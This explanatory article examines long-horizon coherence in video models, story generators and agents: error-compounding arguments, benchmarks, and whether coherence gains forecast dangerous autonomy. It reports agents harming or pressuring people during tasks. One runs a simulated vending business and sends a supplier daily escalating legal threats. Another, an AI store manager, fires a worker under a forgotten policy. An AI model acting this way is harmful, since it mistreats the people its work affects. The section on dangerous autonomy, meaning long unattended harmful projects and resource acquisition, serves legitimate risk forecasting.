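# Coherence over long horizons in AI video, text and agents, and its value for forecasting dangerous autonomy

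## What does it mean to stay coherent over a long horizon?

Long-horizon coherence is the ability of an AI system to keep a long output or course of action consistent. Researchers study it in models that generate video, in language models that write long texts, and in agents, which are language models connected to a program that lets them take actions such as sending emails, running code or buying stock. All of these systems work step by step, and each step depends partly on what the system has already produced, so an early mistake can affect many later steps.

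Video gives the simplest case. *World-T3* (2026) examines a 30-second sequence in which the camera leaves a pool with a flat-roofed pavilion and later returns to it. By then the video model, DreamX-AR, has given the pavilion a pointed roof. Either roof would look fine on its own. Stronger systems make the same kind of mistake. In *SceneMemBench*, Si, Lyu and colleagues (2026) turned the camera away and back in worlds generated by eight models. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 scored highest, but in some of its runs the camera returned to a visibly different place.

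Long text can lose coherence when details about its characters change. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna write a ten-chapter horror story about a discredited priest. Bishop Armitage orders an exorcism in the first chapter, but from the fifth chapter on he is always called Bishop Haldane. The victim's age also changes, from nine to eight.

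*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents by putting language models in charge of a simulated vending-machine business, and it lists forgotten orders among the ways that runs went wrong. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku ordered goods, checked the inventory once before they arrived, and missed the delivery. It remembered the order but lost track of its status, and emailed the supplier daily with legal threats, whose notice period shrank from thirty days to one second. Those models are old now. In *E-Commerce Bench* (August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol ran a simulated shop for a year and finished with about 14 times its starting money. But in *MerchantBench*, a simulated year in which the agent must follow individual orders, the best configuration ended with only 27.3% of the net assets that human participants averaged. Such lapses also happen outside simulations. *An AI store manager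 just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that an AI managing a San Francisco shop dismissed a worker for lateness after forgetting the policy it had written itself.

### How each system builds a sequence

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Generating a sequence this way, with each piece conditioned on the earlier ones, is called autoregressive generation. The model cannot take a token back, though it can write a correction later. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can attend to at once. Anything outside it cannot influence the next token unless some other mechanism brings it back in.

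Many video models produce all the frames of a short clip together, so the comparison with text is loose. It fits better for interactive world models, which generate a navigable scene frame by frame while a user steers the camera. Such a model needs some record of what it has already shown, and designs differ a good deal. Among the systems that Si and colleagues tested, Zing-World 0.5 keeps a limited cache of the start of the sequence and a sliding stretch of recent material, while Matrix-Game 3 looks up old frames whose camera position overlaps with the view the user now wants. Without a reliable record, the model generates details that don't match what it showed before. *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview* (2026) describes turning the camera away and back and finding trees that had not been there before.

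An agent is a language model run in a loop by software called a harness, or scaffold. The harness gives the model the goal and the recent history, carries out whatever action the model requests, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. In most *Vending-Bench* experiments, the harness supplied the last 30,000 tokens of history. It also gave the model three places to store notes, which the model saw only if it requested them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary each day but never retrieved one.

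Unlike the other two sequences, the agent's comes partly from outside the model, as when suppliers reply, customers buy things or commands return errors. A language model writing a story can continue for chapters using only its own output. Researchers call a sequence that a model generates from its own outputs a rollout, and they also use the word for agents, even though some of an agent's sequence comes from outside.

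### Coherence and horizon

Coherence means that later steps stay consistent with earlier ones and with the goal or scene they belong to. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, defines it for agents as keeping actions consistent with "a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan". The representation has to evolve because a good plan changes when the facts do. Likewise, a pavilion in a video should look different from a new angle. Judging coherence therefore means judging whether a change had a reason, which is even harder in fiction. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, sort narrative contradictions into 19 types, from impossible dates to forgotten abilities, but acknowledge that their method cannot tell a deliberate surprise from a mistake.

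Coherence is also a weaker property than correctness. The software around the model in Wan and Chen's story kept a structured record of characters and events. Once the name Haldane entered that record, every later chapter drew on it, so the second half of the book is coherent even though it gives the bishop the wrong name.

Some failures are sudden, like the bishop's. Others are drift, a gradual departure from the starting quality, content or goal. In a 100,000-word story that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with the help of a running summary, a character gives her birth year as 1961. The summary later puts it at "approximately 1963", and near the end of the book her birth date is 6 February 1963. Each rewrite of the summary did little damage by itself. Video drifts in quality as well as content. *DreamForge-World* includes a long rollout in which the colours oversaturate and the textures degrade, and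 only the colours partly recover.

The horizon of a task is the number of dependent steps it requires, regardless of who attempts it. These steps are hard to count in practice because a step may be a token, a frame, a chapter or a purchase, and there is no obvious way to convert between them. Counting the actions in a system's log doesn't give the horizon either. Agents often take fewer actions than people on the same programming task, because they can write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error.

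### Horizon, context and memory

People often use "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory" interchangeably. The main conceptual contribution of Chen and colleagues' survey, which covers 1,547 papers from 2024 to 2026, is to separate them. A task has a long horizon if it needs many steps. A model has long context if it can attend to many tokens at once. A whole system has long-term memory if information from one step or session remains available at a much later one. A single annotator sorted the papers, largely by keyword rules, and a spot check suggested that about one in twenty was misplaced, which affects the survey's counts but hardly affects the distinction.

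Each can occur without the others:

- *Long horizon, short context.* Wan and Chen produced 100,000-word novels in 40 chapters with a prompt that contained no earlier chapter at all. The model saw an outline and a compact record of characters, past events and unkept promises, and it could look up old passages if it chose to.
- *Long context, short horizon.* A user pastes a thousand-page document into a model with a very large window and asks one question about it. The model answers in a single step, and the next session starts from a blank slate.
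- *Long-term memory, short horizon.* An assistant stores a user's preferences and applies them in brief, unrelated conversations, none of which needs much context.

The three are logically independent, but they are still related in practice. *LOCI* (2026), which proposes a memory design for video models, observes that consistency over a long horizon needs both persistent memory and a long context. Some experimental evidence still supports the distinction. Si and colleagues ran two versions of their test. In one, every model received the same recorded footage and generated only the last short turn of the camera; in the other, the model generated the whole journey. When the camera returned from a new viewpoint, Matrix-Game 3.5 was the best of six models at recovering the scene's geometry from recorded footage, but seventh of eight when it had to rely on footage it had generated itself. These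 rankings are consistent with a model that can use a good record but cannot reliably produce one. Only the rankings can be compared, because the two versions use different scoring methods.

Backlund and Petersson asked whether agents' runs collapsed when the context filled up. Across nine models, the day the history reached its 30,000-token limit barely correlated with the day sales stopped (0.167). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after reaching the limit. Nine averages from early 2025 are limited evidence, but they count against the simple view that long tasks fail because the context is full.

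### Four ways of being long

Even when the horizon is defined by the task, "long" can refer to the number of steps, the length of the output, the time the system runs, or the time a person would need for the same work. These measures can differ widely. A single *Vending-Bench* run lasted up to 2,000 messages and took five to ten hours. It used about 25 million tokens, but most of these were probably recent history that the harness fed back in at every turn, so the text the model wrote must have been far shorter. The one person who tried the task worked for five hours and got through about 67 simulated days, while o3-mini reached day 222, so the human time does not measure quite the same job.

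Simulated time can also confuse, because a long simulated period need not contain much work. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a successor test that spans a full simulated year, but in the original version one command skipped to the next morning.

Forecasters mostly measure horizons in human working time. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the figure describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, so a system with an eight-hour time horizon might finish an eight-hour task in a few hours.

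A task is long in this sense when its later steps depend on earlier ones, not just when it takes many hours. METR gives the example of a thousand mathematics problems that take an hour each. Solving them all is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one without communicating, and a mistake in one problem would not affect the others. METR contrasts this with debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried, so adding people would not help much.

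The same test applies to video and text. A video of a single walk through one house has a longer horizon than a thousand unrelated clips, however many minutes the clips fill. A novel is harder to keep consistent than a thousand separate encyclopedia entries because, as Wan and Chen point out, each new passage must be compatible with everything already established. If each of a thousand steps had to agree with every other, there would be 499,500 pairs to keep consistent. Real tasks have far fewer, since most sentences in a novel don't constrain most others. Independent problems have none, which is why the definition of horizon counts only dependent steps.

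### The two claims

The first claim to examine is that the same limit holds back video models, long-form writers and agents. If so, the pavilion, the bishop and the missed delivery are examples of the same failure, and whatever reduces it in one kind of system should reduce it in the others. The idea is attractive because the systems work in similar ways, and because small errors may compound when a system builds on its own output, a suspicion that mathematics can make more precise. People in the field have made weaker versions of the claim, about agents alone. Backlund and Petersson cite a 2024 speculation by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that long-term coherence was what impressive models lacked to become useful digital workers. Chen and colleagues argue that the primary bottleneck to lasting real-world use is the gap between what a model can do in one step and what a system can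 reliably finish over many.

The second claim is that the easing of this limit would give early warning of dangerous autonomy, meaning an AI system's ability to pursue a long and seriously harmful course of action without human help. In a 2025 explanation of why it let a model run a small shop in its office, Anthropic wrote that models need to work for days or weeks without intervention to be economically useful. The same endurance would help a model carry out a harmful project. Running a shop also involves acquiring money and managing resources, which Backlund and Petersson note are required in many hypothetical AI disasters. They also worry that developers who train systems to score well on their test may advance the ability it was meant to monitor.

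Forecasters care about coherence because waiting for most dangerous abilities to appear is not a safe way to measure them. They need something that testers can measure on harmless tasks and that changes early enough for companies and governments to respond. METR tends to prioritize evaluations that inform judgements about autonomy risk. If coherence in video is related to coherence in agents, forecasters have more evidence to use, since a jump in the coherence of generated video, which anyone can see, would tell them something about agents whose abilities are harder to observe. Otherwise, it is a mistake to treat a steady ten-minute video as a sign of capable agents.

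Either claim could be true without the other. Agents might have a limit that video models don't share, and its easing could still be a good warning of dangerous autonomy. Or a single limit might govern all three kinds of system but give no useful warning, because the dangerous abilities need little coherence or because they arrive at the same time as it does.

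## Why would small errors grow with length?

In the simplest model of a long task, every step has the same chance of success, p, and the task fails if any step fails. A task of t steps then succeeds with probability p^t. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

The longest horizon H that such a system completes at a success rate s satisfies p^H = s. Taking logarithms gives H = ln(s)/ln(p). The table gives H in steps.

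| Step accuracy | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long. A system that gets 99.99% of steps right can therefore handle tasks ten times as long as one that gets 99.9% right, even though a test of single steps would barely distinguish them. The horizon shrinks sharply when the required success rate rises, so a system that completes 693 steps half the time can manage only 10 if it has to succeed 99% of the time.

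### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, used this formula to argue against autoregressive language models on 24 March 2023, at the New York University debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023). He described all possible sequences of tokens as a tree in which the correct answers form a small part. If each token has a probability e of leaving that part, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)^n, which is p^t with p = 1−e and t = n. In a thread after the debate, preserved on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training can lower e but wrote that it cannot eliminate the problem. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called these models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

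The conclusion assumes that errors are independent of one another and that a model never recovers from one. LeCun has openly acknowledged the first assumption. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that he called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a September 2025 slide that states it outright. He still holds the broader view, and told an audience in April 2026 that large language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

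The formula p^t requires a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far, never changes. This is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a step accuracy of 99.9%, and half are hard, with 98.1%. The average is 99%, so p^t predicts that 0.7% of 500-step tasks succeed. But about 61% of the easy tasks would succeed and almost none of the hard ones, for an overall rate of about 30%. The hazard rate falls over time because the hard tasks fail early, so the remaining tasks are mostly easy.

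Real systems do both worse and better than the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 agent episodes by ten models. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758^4, or 33%, but Qwen3 completed only 22.2%. The average over all ten models started at 76.3% and should have fallen to about 34% on the longer tasks, but it fell only to 50.5% and then stayed roughly flat on the longest tasks. Averaging strong and weak models slows the decline for the same reason that mixing easy and hard tasks does, so the average is a poor guide to any single model.

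*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on repetitive tasks, the share of flawless sequences fell faster than exponentially with length. Earlier mistakes cannot explain this, because a sequence with a mistake has already failed. Length itself, or the growing context that comes with it, must make even a flawless run harder to continue.

### Errors that a system can undo

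The assumption that a model never recovers has a much larger effect. Suppose a system is either correct or erroneous at each step. If it is correct, it becomes erroneous at the next step with probability e. If it is erroneous, it becomes correct with probability r, the recovery rate. If c is the chance that it is correct now, the chance one step later is c(1−e) + (1−c)r. Over many steps, this chance settles at r/(r+e), where errors and recoveries balance.

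With an error rate of 0.01 and no recovery, only 0.7% of runs are still correct after 500 steps. With a recovery rate of 0.2, the system is in the correct state about 95% of the time, however long it runs. It still makes about five errors in 500 steps, but each lasts only five steps on average. The share of time spent in the correct state depends on the ratio of the two rates, so if the recovery rate were also 0.01, it would be half.

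Recovery leaves the chance of a flawless run at 0.7%. It helps when only the final state matters, as with a program that has to work in the end, but not when a single bad step can't be undone, as with a payment to the wrong person.

LeCun's e is also ambiguous. It could be the chance that a token takes the model outside the set of all correct answers, which makes recovery impossible by definition. But an answer that includes a mistake and its correction may still belong to that set, in which case e is much smaller than the rate of visible mistakes. If e is instead the rate of visible mistakes, recovery is possible and (1−e)^n underestimates how often the model ends up right.

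Critics of the argument have mostly pointed to ways of recovering from errors. One reader of the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* commented that models which write out their reasoning can revise a wrong answer and finish with a right one, so the chance of being wrong can go down as well as up. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) calculate that an error rate of 0.01 per token gives a chance of about 0.86 of at least one error within 200 tokens. They accept this arithmetic but argue that it shows only a failure to carry out a plan, and that a program around the model could check each step, go back when it finds an error and try something else.

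Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing this by fitting both the p^t formula and a two-state model to success rates at different lengths. If the two-state model fits better, the important comparison is between models with and without a checker, and LeCun's case for abandoning autoregressive models is weaker. Miranda's example of a checker is the one built into the proof-writing language Lean, which accepts or rejects each step of a mathematical proof.

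Many errors have no such checker. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) therefore splits the erroneous state into announced errors, such as a malformed command that returns an error message, and silent errors, such as a valid command with the wrong meaning. Each kind has its own recovery rate. Suppose the two kinds are equally common and together occur at 1% of steps. If the agent recovers from announced errors at a rate of 0.5 per step and from silent ones at 0.02, it spends less than 1% of its time under an announced error and about 20% under a silent one. The paper's model also has a parameter for how much damage an error does while it lasts. Severe errors with quick recovery can look much like mild errors with slow recovery, so the paper checks whether its data can separate the two.

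In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, looking for recoveries from errors. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. These results suggest that noticing an error and undoing it are separate abilities. They don't show that the recovery rate is zero, because a run in which the agents had repaired their mistakes would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

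### Errors of degree

Not every error is simply present or absent. A frame can be slightly too bright, or a character slightly out of character. A simple model of such drift is x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b, where x is the distance from where the sequence should be, b is the new error that each step adds, and a is the share of the existing error that carries over. Starting from zero with b = 1, the error after 100 steps depends almost entirely on a:

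- *a = 0.9.* Each step removes a tenth of the existing error. The total levels off at b/(1−a), which is 10.
- *a = 1.* Nothing corrects or amplifies the error, so it grows by the same amount each step and reaches 100.
- *a = 1.05.* Existing error feeds on itself. The total is b(a^t − 1)/(a − 1), or about 2,610.

After only 10 steps, the totals are 6.5, 10 and 12.6. It is therefore hard to tell from short sequences whether a system will remain stable over longer ones, especially if the measurements are noisy.

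*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) offers encouraging but limited evidence that drift can level off. It used GPT-4.1 as a stand-in for a speaker who keeps to the goal, and measured how far the predictions of three open models departed from GPT-4.1's during conversations. The gap levelled off, and reminders of the goal lowered the level at which it was estimated to settle, from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smallest Llama model. But one of the two tests lasted only eight turns. The paper also inferred that something was pulling the models back because larger gaps tended to shrink at the next turn, but random fluctuation alone would produce that pattern. Even if the gap stops growing, it may still be too large for the models to be useful.

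### Training on correct histories

The usual explanation for why an error would make later errors more likely is exposure bias. During training, a language model learns to predict each token from the real text before it, a method called teacher forcing. In use, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. A commenter in the forum thread gives the example of ChatGPT analysing a chess game. If it wrongly writes that the queen was captured, it is then continuing a kind of text that chess books do not contain, and it goes on as if the capture had happened. Experiments on long text have since measured this effect, which researchers call self-conditioning.

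The same commenter made a more general argument from information theory. If a model's predictions differ at all from the process that produced its training text, long sequences from the model become exponentially less probable, under that process, than real ones of the same length. The post's author replied that this holds for almost any two sources that differ, so it does not show that the model's text stops making sense. A new writer does not have to reproduce an old one's books, as long as each passage is a sensible continuation of the text before it.

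Researchers in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert, worked on this problem long before large language models existed. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that if a learner makes the wrong choice with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, its expected total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most εT², where the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. The bound grows with the square of T because a first error can happen at any of T steps, with probability ε each time, and can spoil up to T steps. For example, if a self-driving car's training data come from a good driver who never leaves the lane, the car has no examples of how to steer back from the verge.

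Some problems are this bad. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula from an earlier example in which a learner predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs. The formula matches a task in which one slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip reverses it. With a 1% error rate, a learner that always saw the correct history would make one mistake in 100 outputs on average, compared with about 29 when it relies on its own outputs.

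But εT² is a worst-case bound that holds however the learner behaves in unfamiliar situations. With an error rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the bound is 1,000 mistakes, which is the most that could happen anyway. A language model trained on plenty of text containing errors and corrections may do far better.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), trains the learner on situations it reaches itself. The learner acts, and the expert records what it would have done in each situation. These answers are added to the training data, the learner retrains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. Ross and colleagues proved that one of the resulting learners has an extra cost of at most about uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

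If u is small, meaning that the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the cost grows in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task even for the expert, u can be as large as T, and the cost is again of order εT². The guarantee also requires an expert who can answer questions throughout training, and a learning method whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. ε is now the error rate that the best available learner achieves on the situations that came up during training, which may be harder than those the expert encounters.

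The theorem doesn't directly cover today's language models, because no human expert supplies the right next token for every piece of text a model generates. The forum commenter doubted that a large enough collection of model mistakes and corrections would ever exist. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, but typically gives it a score rather than the expert's answer. In his 2023 thread, LeCun argued that one form of this, training on human feedback, might lower e without changing the exponential. In the two-state model, practice on its own mistakes could also raise a model's recovery rate, which LeCun seems to have overlooked. Developers of video models have adopted a related idea and train models on their own rollouts.

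Text may also have an advantage over physical control because tokens are discrete. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when a robot can choose from a continuous range of movements, the error of simple imitators can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the physical system is stable. In the drift model, this corresponds to a value of a above 1. For discrete tokens, the growth is at most polynomial. If the physical system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential growth. In the stable case, more varied demonstrations can prevent it, and carrying out several predicted actions before looking again also helped in the paper's experiments. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. Video frames share some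 features with continuous actions, but these theorems are about controlling physical systems and do not establish that video models drift exponentially.

### When the penalty disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that learning from recordings alone need not suffer on long tasks, although the εT² bound had for years seemed to show that it must. They studied learners that minimise log loss, the objective used to train language models, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to what actually happened. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's shortfall is at most about R·log|Π|/n, a bound that does not include the length of the task. Here R is the largest possible total reward, log|Π| measures how many different behaviours the learner could represent, and n is the number of demonstrations.

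Ross and Bagnell's theorem still holds, but it takes the error rate per step as given. Log loss summed over all the steps measures how well the model fits the whole sequence, so enough demonstrations limit the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence. For that limit to hold as sequences get longer, the error rate per step has to fall. Longer demonstrations make this easier because each one contains more data, though it still counts as one demonstration in the sample size.

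The most demanding condition is that the model class, the set of behaviours the learner could represent, contains the expert's exact behaviour. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, and the total reward must not grow with length. If rewards add up step by step, the shortfall grows in proportion to length. It then grows with the square of length if each step has separate parameters, and it can do so if the expert acts partly at random, as anyone writing prose does. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the shortfall did not increase with length. Results for language generation were similar but less clear.

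Probably no deployed model meets the main condition, which requires that some setting of the model's parameters exactly reproduce the process that wrote its training text. The theorem also covers only tasks of the same length as the demonstrations, so it does not apply to a model trained on hour-long tasks and then given a week-long one.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when no model in the class is exactly right, next-token training can produce a model whose error exceeds that of the best model in the class by a factor that grows at least in proportion to H, the sequence length. Error here is squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions over whole sequences differ. No adjustment to the loss at each token can remove this factor in the worst case. Another method could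 in principle keep the factor constant with the same data, but that method is computationally impractical.

This left open how much of the penalty a practical method could avoid. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) answers the question for learners that must return a model from the original class. It gives an efficient algorithm that reduces the factor to order √H and proves, under a standard assumption about which problems computers cannot solve quickly, that no efficient algorithm of this kind can do better in general.

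Suppose the best model in the class has a squared distance of one in a million from the truth, and sequences are H = 10,000 tokens long. Using that model would lower quality by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring constants, multiplying the squared distance by H raises this limit to 0.1, and multiplying it by √H raises the limit to 0.01.

Jiang and colleagues give an example in which greater length does harm even though early errors don't cause later ones. A model with a single parameter handles two kinds of prompt. After a common prompt, the correct output is a series of fair coin flips. After a rare prompt, which occurs with probability 1/H, the correct output is all ones. Setting the parameter to zero gets the common case exactly right and fails only on the rare one. But log loss is summed over every token, so a rare sequence of H badly predicted tokens has enough weight to push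 the parameter to the opposite extreme. The model then favours ones very slightly after the common prompt too, and over H tokens this adds up to a large error. Unlimited data and perfect optimisation would not help. Exposure bias is not the cause either, because no token in this example depends on the ones before it.

The √H result applies to models with two possible tokens, fixed features and bounded parameters, whereas modern networks learn their own features and choose among many thousands of tokens. The lower bound also comes from specially constructed problems, which ordinary text may not resemble. Even where the √H factor applies, it multiplies the best-in-class error, which can be smaller for a larger model. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a deployed model's mistakes to grow with the square root of length.

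All these results concern how well a training objective can work, but training may also fail to find a good model that exists. Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated this with a task in which the model is given a map of several paths leading out from a central point and has to write out the one that reaches a given goal. During training, teacher forcing gives the model the correct path so far, so it can get every move after the first right by looking up the next connection. Only the first move requires looking ahead, and models of two different architectures never learned to make it reliably, although working backwards from the goal makes the task easy.

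Here the model is likely to go wrong at the first real decision, so the error does not build up. A checker that makes the model try again would hide the problem without giving the model a plan. Training the model to predict several tokens at once fixed the failure in some settings, which suggests that the training objective caused it, not step-by-step generation.

### A few decisions that matter

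The path task also shows that some tokens matter far more than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) use this point to reply to LeCun in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They cite studies suggesting that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. These key tokens include factual claims, logical connectives and changes of topic, while grammar and nearby words largely determine the rest. If a text of n tokens has k key ones, its chance of being correct is about (1−e_key)^k × (1−e_non)^(n−k), where e_key and e_non are the error rates for the two kinds. They expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates, so the chance of a correct text would depend almost entirely on k.

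Concentrating errors in key tokens does not by itself raise the chance of a flawless text. If a model errs on 0.1% of tokens, it produces 1,000 tokens without an error about 37% of the time. If the same number of errors all fall on 90 key tokens of those 1,000, the error rate for the key tokens is about 1.1%, and the chance of a flawless text is still about 37%.

The reply works only if k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than the text. Suppose the error rate on key tokens is 1% and other tokens are always right. If 9% of tokens are key, a 1,000-token text succeeds about 40% of the time and a 10,000-token text about 0.01% of the time, so success still decays exponentially with length. If k is the square root of n, the longer text has only 100 key tokens and succeeds about 37% of the time, and if k stops growing, the risk of failure stops growing too.

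Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows more slowly than length. The measurements they cite give the share of key tokens, and if that share were constant, k would grow in proportion to length. They support their hypothesis with the success of methods that compress long contexts heavily and lose little accuracy, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark. The hypothesis is more plausible for a long report, which may elaborate on a few early decisions, than for an agent running a shop, which has to make new ones every day. For forecasting, k is also closer than n to the horizon of a task, since most tokens are not separate dependent steps.

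## Where does long text go wrong?

A model that fails on a long task may have had a bad plan, lacked necessary knowledge, or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that removes the first two possibilities. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets a word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The task measures only how well the model executes the plan, because the words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge.

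The models were scored on task accuracy, the share of runs without any mistake so far, and turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the latest update is right even if the previous total was wrong. If the true total is 40 but the model has 50, and the next number is 7, an answer of 57 counts as a correct turn in a failed task. With one word per turn, turn accuracy is the same as step accuracy.

Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet the task accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the best of them, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, by the formula p^t, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.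 Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Turn accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. In an ordinary run, both happen together. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, keeping the format and number of turns the same. They then measured accuracy at turn 100.

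When the history was entirely correct, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further the more errors the history contained, an effect called self-conditioning. Making the models larger removed only the length effect. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still got worse after a flawed one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from a few examples, because a model that is good at continuing patterns will also continue a pattern of wrong answers.

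Thinking before answering fixed this problem, at least on this task. Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason first were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not fix it. The thinking models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier totals, so they presumably added up the numbers again from the words, which were still in the context. This avoids building on a wrong total, but it works only while the original information is available and short enough to process again.

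Other remedies were less reliable. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, but this suits a task where only the last total matters. Telling models to check the previous total first helped Gemma 3 early on, but the checks used up its context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These results are from 2025, and today's models are several generations newer. Adding up a list is not strictly sequential, because a model can in principle add many numbers in parallel.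 A version with matrix multiplication, which is harder to do in parallel, showed the same large benefit from reasoning.

Newer models still lose accuracy on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (October 2026) tests models on building 3D scenes in code, where each event has to cause the next. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.1 running in the Claude Code harness, scored about a fifth as much on 13-step scenes as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in its own coding harness, Codex CLI. The task also requires planning and a grasp of mechanics, so it cannot isolate execution the way the running sum does.

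Later work has found self-conditioning in other settings, with more mixed results on the effect of model size. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small coding models lost 6.1 percentage points when their context included their own failed program, but nothing when it included a similar amount of code from other tasks. The penalty faded at 7 billion parameters. However, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives examples of earlier replies introducing errors into later ones even in GPT-5.2, a stronger model. Removing the earlier replies avoided the errors. These examples do not show how often this happens.

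*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested models on spatial puzzles with and without two wrong answers in their context. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy without the wrong answers only moderately predicted its accuracy with them (a correlation of 0.52), and GPT-4.1 showed no clear relationship between the two. A model can therefore fail at problems it normally solves with confidence when its context contains wrong answers.

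### Mistakes that persist

An error can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records with thinking turned off. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had seen so far, add two numbers and flag any code that had appeared before. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps across 20 runs. Serval then changed one line of the history so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number.

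Each of those later steps correctly added one, so none would have lowered turn accuracy as Sinha and colleagues define it. The model did not get back to the true count on its own, but when a program repeated that count before every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

Other additions to the context made the count, which had been perfect, go wrong in every run. One was a block of irrelevant text before each record. Another was a list of codes already seen, which Serval had added to help the model spot duplicates. The list did reduce errors with duplicates. In the original runs, those errors had risen from 0.19% to 1.1% per step after step 200. Some were missed repeats of codes from much earlier, and many were false alarms about codes the model had never seen. A single score for the whole task would have hidden these differences.

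### Noise that builds up with length

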